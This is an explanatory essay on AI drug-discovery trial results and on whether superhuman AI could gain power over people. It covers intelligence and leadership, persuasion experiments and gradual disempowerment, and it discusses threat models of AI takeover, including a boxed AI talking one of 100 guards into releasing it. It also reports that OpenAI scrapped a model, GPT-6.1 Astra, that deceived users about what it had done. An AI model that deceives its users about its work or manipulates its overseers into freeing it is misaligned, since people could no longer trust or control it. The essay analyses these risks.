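| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | In a 12-week Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on a placebo | Phase 3 results expected in October 2029 |
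| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials under way | Results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is a pill that cleared patients' skin at rates that had mostly required injections, reports AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet. But it is the weakest example of AI discovery. The company Nimbus found it by combining physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the drug acts on a protein that researchers already knew was a promising target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

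Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can discover something new, because generative AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks, and nobody had previously linked that protein to this disease. The evidence is much weaker because the 71 patients were split between several doses and a placebo. The Phase 3 trial will treat about 320 people for a year each, and no amount of intelligence can shorten that treatment period.

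Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau reports that a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. 吴 (2026), in *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？* ("Why can't AI transform drug development yet?"), quotes a Chinese researcher, Zhao Yu, who puts the success rate of AI-discovered molecules at 80 to 90% in Phase 1, well above the industry's average, and about 40% in Phase 2. He calls the Phase 2 rate average, although the same article gives a rate of 25.6% for new drugs in general and the FDA's rough figure is 33%. With so few AI-discovered drugs, the true rate could easily be higher or lower than 40%.

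A difference between the phases would make sense. Phase 1 mostly depends on the molecule, and AI has become good at designing molecules, but Phase 2 also depends on whether the target causes the disease. Koller compares AI drugs to well-made keys that often fit the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug projects under way in 2024 were aimed at 37 targets, which suggests that companies know of few targets they trust. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2.

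These results can't show what a superintelligence would achieve in medicine, or even what the best models of 2026 can do. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so the trials are testing the drug-design methods of that time. AI improves several times over while doctors test one of the drugs it designed. If development times stay roughly as they are, doctors won't know until the 2030s whether most of the drugs AI designs today work.

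## Whether greater intelligence brings control over people and institutions

A superintelligence could not make a year-long drug trial finish sooner, but it might persuade officials to approve the drug without one. Many limits on what a machine can do are rules that people maintain, and a machine that could get people to do what it wanted would not be bound by those rules. Sceptics answer that the cleverest people have rarely ruled, and that the rest of us will have AI too.

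### Geniuses without power

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has far more power than Alice, but hardly any of it comes from his own mind. He inherits what earlier people discovered, and he lives among banks and communication networks that let millions of strangers work together.

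Grace thinks intelligence makes only a modest difference within a single society. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, has little influence on the world.

Grace argues that people differ greatly in some mental skills, in reply to the possible objection that they are too alike for such comparisons to be informative. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and by rough estimates 400 to 2,800 points separate an amateur from someone who moves at random. In her view, if skill at thinking reliably brought power, we should see the effect in differences this large.

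Grace also uses the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo a whole society at making weapons. The machine's influence would also depend on its legal and social position. An AI cannot own a house, sign contracts or vote, as Bob can, and its owner would keep whatever it earned. Employers might also avoid an AI if they could not tell what its goals were.

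### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company may not know for years whether its strategy was good. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI with long-term goals of its own, but they doubt it would have a large advantage over people using AI tools that have only short-term goals.

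Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the further ahead an event is, the harder it is to predict. A sophisticated forecast beats a simple rule of thumb at first, but its errors grow until it does no better than the rule, which anyone can apply. A cleverer forecaster therefore has a large advantage over days or months but hardly any over decades. Chaos limits weather forecasts in this way, and Barak and Edelman expect something similar in politics and business, where plans depend on many people who are hard to predict.

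Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain its suggestions, such as selling a product at a loss to increase market share. If an AI chief executive's strategy were too complicated to explain, the board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think few boards would do so, and that the AI-run firm would have little advantage anyway.

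Their evidence about leaders comes from a study of Swedish men by Dal Bó and colleagues, who used scores from the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
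| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of large companies average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly the top fifth and well below the average for doctors.

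The table shows that intelligence alone doesn't make someone a leader, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would be useless. The heads of larger companies score higher than those of smaller ones. Leaders could also have moderate scores if leadership requires many traits at once. Suppose leadership depended equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence. Someone three standard deviations above average in leadership would then typically be only one above average in intelligence, which is close to the figure for the heads of large companies.

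A reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. Another pointed out that scientists, too, work towards distant goals. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

Barak and Edelman also thought that long-term planning would be hard to teach a machine by trial and error. If a system is rewarded only at the end, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps but only one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. Their example of a successful language model at the time was GPT-3. AI agents can now finish a day's programming work, so developers have greatly extended the length of tasks AI can handle, but a company's strategy may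 take years.

They argue that people could also use AI to defend themselves, for example by writing provably secure software to keep a hostile AI out of important systems. Like Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*, this argument depends on people having AI tools they can trust.

### One clever person or a whole organisation

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI should not be compared to a single genius. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human expert needs years of training and nobody can copy her. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, run it without breaks and retrain it quickly for a new task. An employee works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a machine that never rests does about four times as much work, even if it thinks no faster than a person and has no copies.

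Grace accepts much of this. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating, so they might compete with us more successfully than the comparison with a lone genius suggests. She thinks much depends on how much thinking the machines do in total. They probably could not take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million present-day civilisations.

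This also changes the lesson of the Manhattan Project. A hundred thousand copies of a machine might replace the project's hundred thousand people, though one machine could not, if somebody gave them laboratories and uranium. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue more generally that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if we change the argument slightly, as we do here by replacing one machine with many.

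Grace also objects that the argument for an AI takeover would seem to apply to companies. They already do things that no individual could, they seek power, and their goals differ from those of society, yet people mostly keep them under control. The obvious answer is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to a newspaper. Grace anticipates this and says that the argument about AI should then include it. It is a good answer, but it makes the danger depend on how far organisations can do without people.

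### What experiments on persuasion have found

An AI with no robots or legal rights needs people to act for it, even if there are a million copies of it. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much in getting people to do so. They give the example of persuading a dog to give up a bone, where being cleverer than the dog is not enough. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of participants to measure how well AI persuades people.

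In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by about 12 points relative to a control group.

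The experiment comes close to measuring how much intelligence helps with persuasion. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The later stages of training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a program to predict which of a dozen replies would change someone's mind the most. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

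The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the most persuasive methods also tended to produce more false claims. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

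*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, which shows that it won because it could produce far more arguments in the same time.

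People may change their minds without acting differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the increase in signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

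All these researchers paid people to hold a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

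The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. Participants who did see it mentioned changed their views little, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full argument. Participants also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. But Velez and colleagues had kept the chatbot restrained, and a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might change people's views more.

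| Experiment | Immediate effect of AI | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political opinions | Up to about 12 points out of 100 | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, opinions, against human experts | 12.9 points among people who answered again later | 1.9 points after a median of ten months |
| The same study, donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more, against 7 pence for professional canvassers | Nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |
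| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, petitions | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed | No figure |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of occasional arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | No figure |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | No figure |

### How far this is from mind control

The AI in these experiments had much less power over people than the mind control of fiction, which can make almost anyone do almost anything indefinitely. It moved people part of the way on questions of policy, and most of the effect wore off within months. It also persuaded people to take small actions, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus, but nobody emptied a bank account or betrayed an employer. Larger models may not change this quickly. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points, a model trained with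 a million times as much would gain less than 10 points, though nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far.

An average can still be misleading, because a machine may not need to persuade most people. Bostrom's superintelligence on an isolated computer needs only one person to let it out. If it could talk to 100 guards, and each independently had a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The petition experiments suggest that the greatest risk is a guard who already sympathises with the machine. No experiment has tested persuasion with stakes like these, so the results are much stronger evidence against mass mind control than against a single disastrous mistake.

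### Handing over decisions because it pays

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way for humanity to lose control that requires neither a plot nor unusual powers of persuasion. They begin by explaining why economies, cultures and governments serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, and these institutions also need their work. Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run offices, which gives even dictators a reason to keep their subjects reasonably content.

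If AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments have less reason to serve people. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a competitor that lets AI decide, so managers who resist lose business. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens, while those companies use their wealth to influence the government. Each of these decisions benefits whoever makes it, even if nearly everyone would reject the final result.

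In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this, and making each AI do what its owner wants would not be enough.

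Oil offers a rough test of the argument that governments give citizens a say because they need them. Several states that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do most of the country's work.

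*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar scenarios for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted. A financial crash or political backlash could interrupt it, and slow change would give people time to react. Kulveit and colleagues answer that losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. For example, voters could try to protect jobs by law, but by then the companies replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying.

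### Personal agents with their users' passwords

Individuals have begun to delegate too. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts their users connect. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended them on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they can take on "ongoing responsibilities". For example, a Dot might find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

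Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The same article reports that he promoted Muse heavily the week before Dots launched, presenting it as a new peer to Instagram and WhatsApp.

The prisoner in the bare cell had to talk a guard into fetching her a telephone, but users connect personal agents to their email and shopping accounts without the agents having to persuade them. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, this increases the agent's access to resources and its delegated authority, but not its intelligence. Each user hands over very little and can take it back by disconnecting the accounts. Approval is a safeguard as long as people read what they approve, but many will probably stop reading after a hundred sensible requests.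 Some of the power goes to the company rather than the agent. If Meta earns money whenever Muse buys something, it has a reason to make buying very easy.

Grace expected people to hesitate before giving work to machines they could not trust. The day before the launch of Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Distrust helped keep that model out of the job, as Grace would predict, but Dots still launched with another AI model, GPT-6 Astra.

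### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Asterisk published the joint statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen represented the *AI 2027* scenario, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor represented the more reassuring view in "AI as Normal Technology". The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together.

They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", and that AI would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They described strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, work independently and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people. Strong AGI in this sense is comparable to an organisation rather than to one clever person.

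They also agreed that nobody knows how to make AI reliably act as people want, so people should assume that any system might have the wrong goals and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. In their view, current AIs should not independently control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Both sides want independent audits of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a fast one is possible.

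One of their shared forecasts was too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science. They expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within a year of the forecast. They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Personal agents now provide a test of that forecast.

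The two sides still disagree about how strong AGI would develop and whether safeguards would control it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress, and they expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as limits on access, can work on weaker systems, but expect them to fail against increasingly superhuman ones. They would consider giving AIs important responsibilities one day, after rigorous proof that the systems were safe.

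Both sides consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good, because it brings benefits and helps people learn about the technology's weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in that spread. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and government decisions would not remove the danger, because it also comes from uses that neither side would call critical, such as a firm letting AI choose its suppliers or a customer letting an agent do the shopping.
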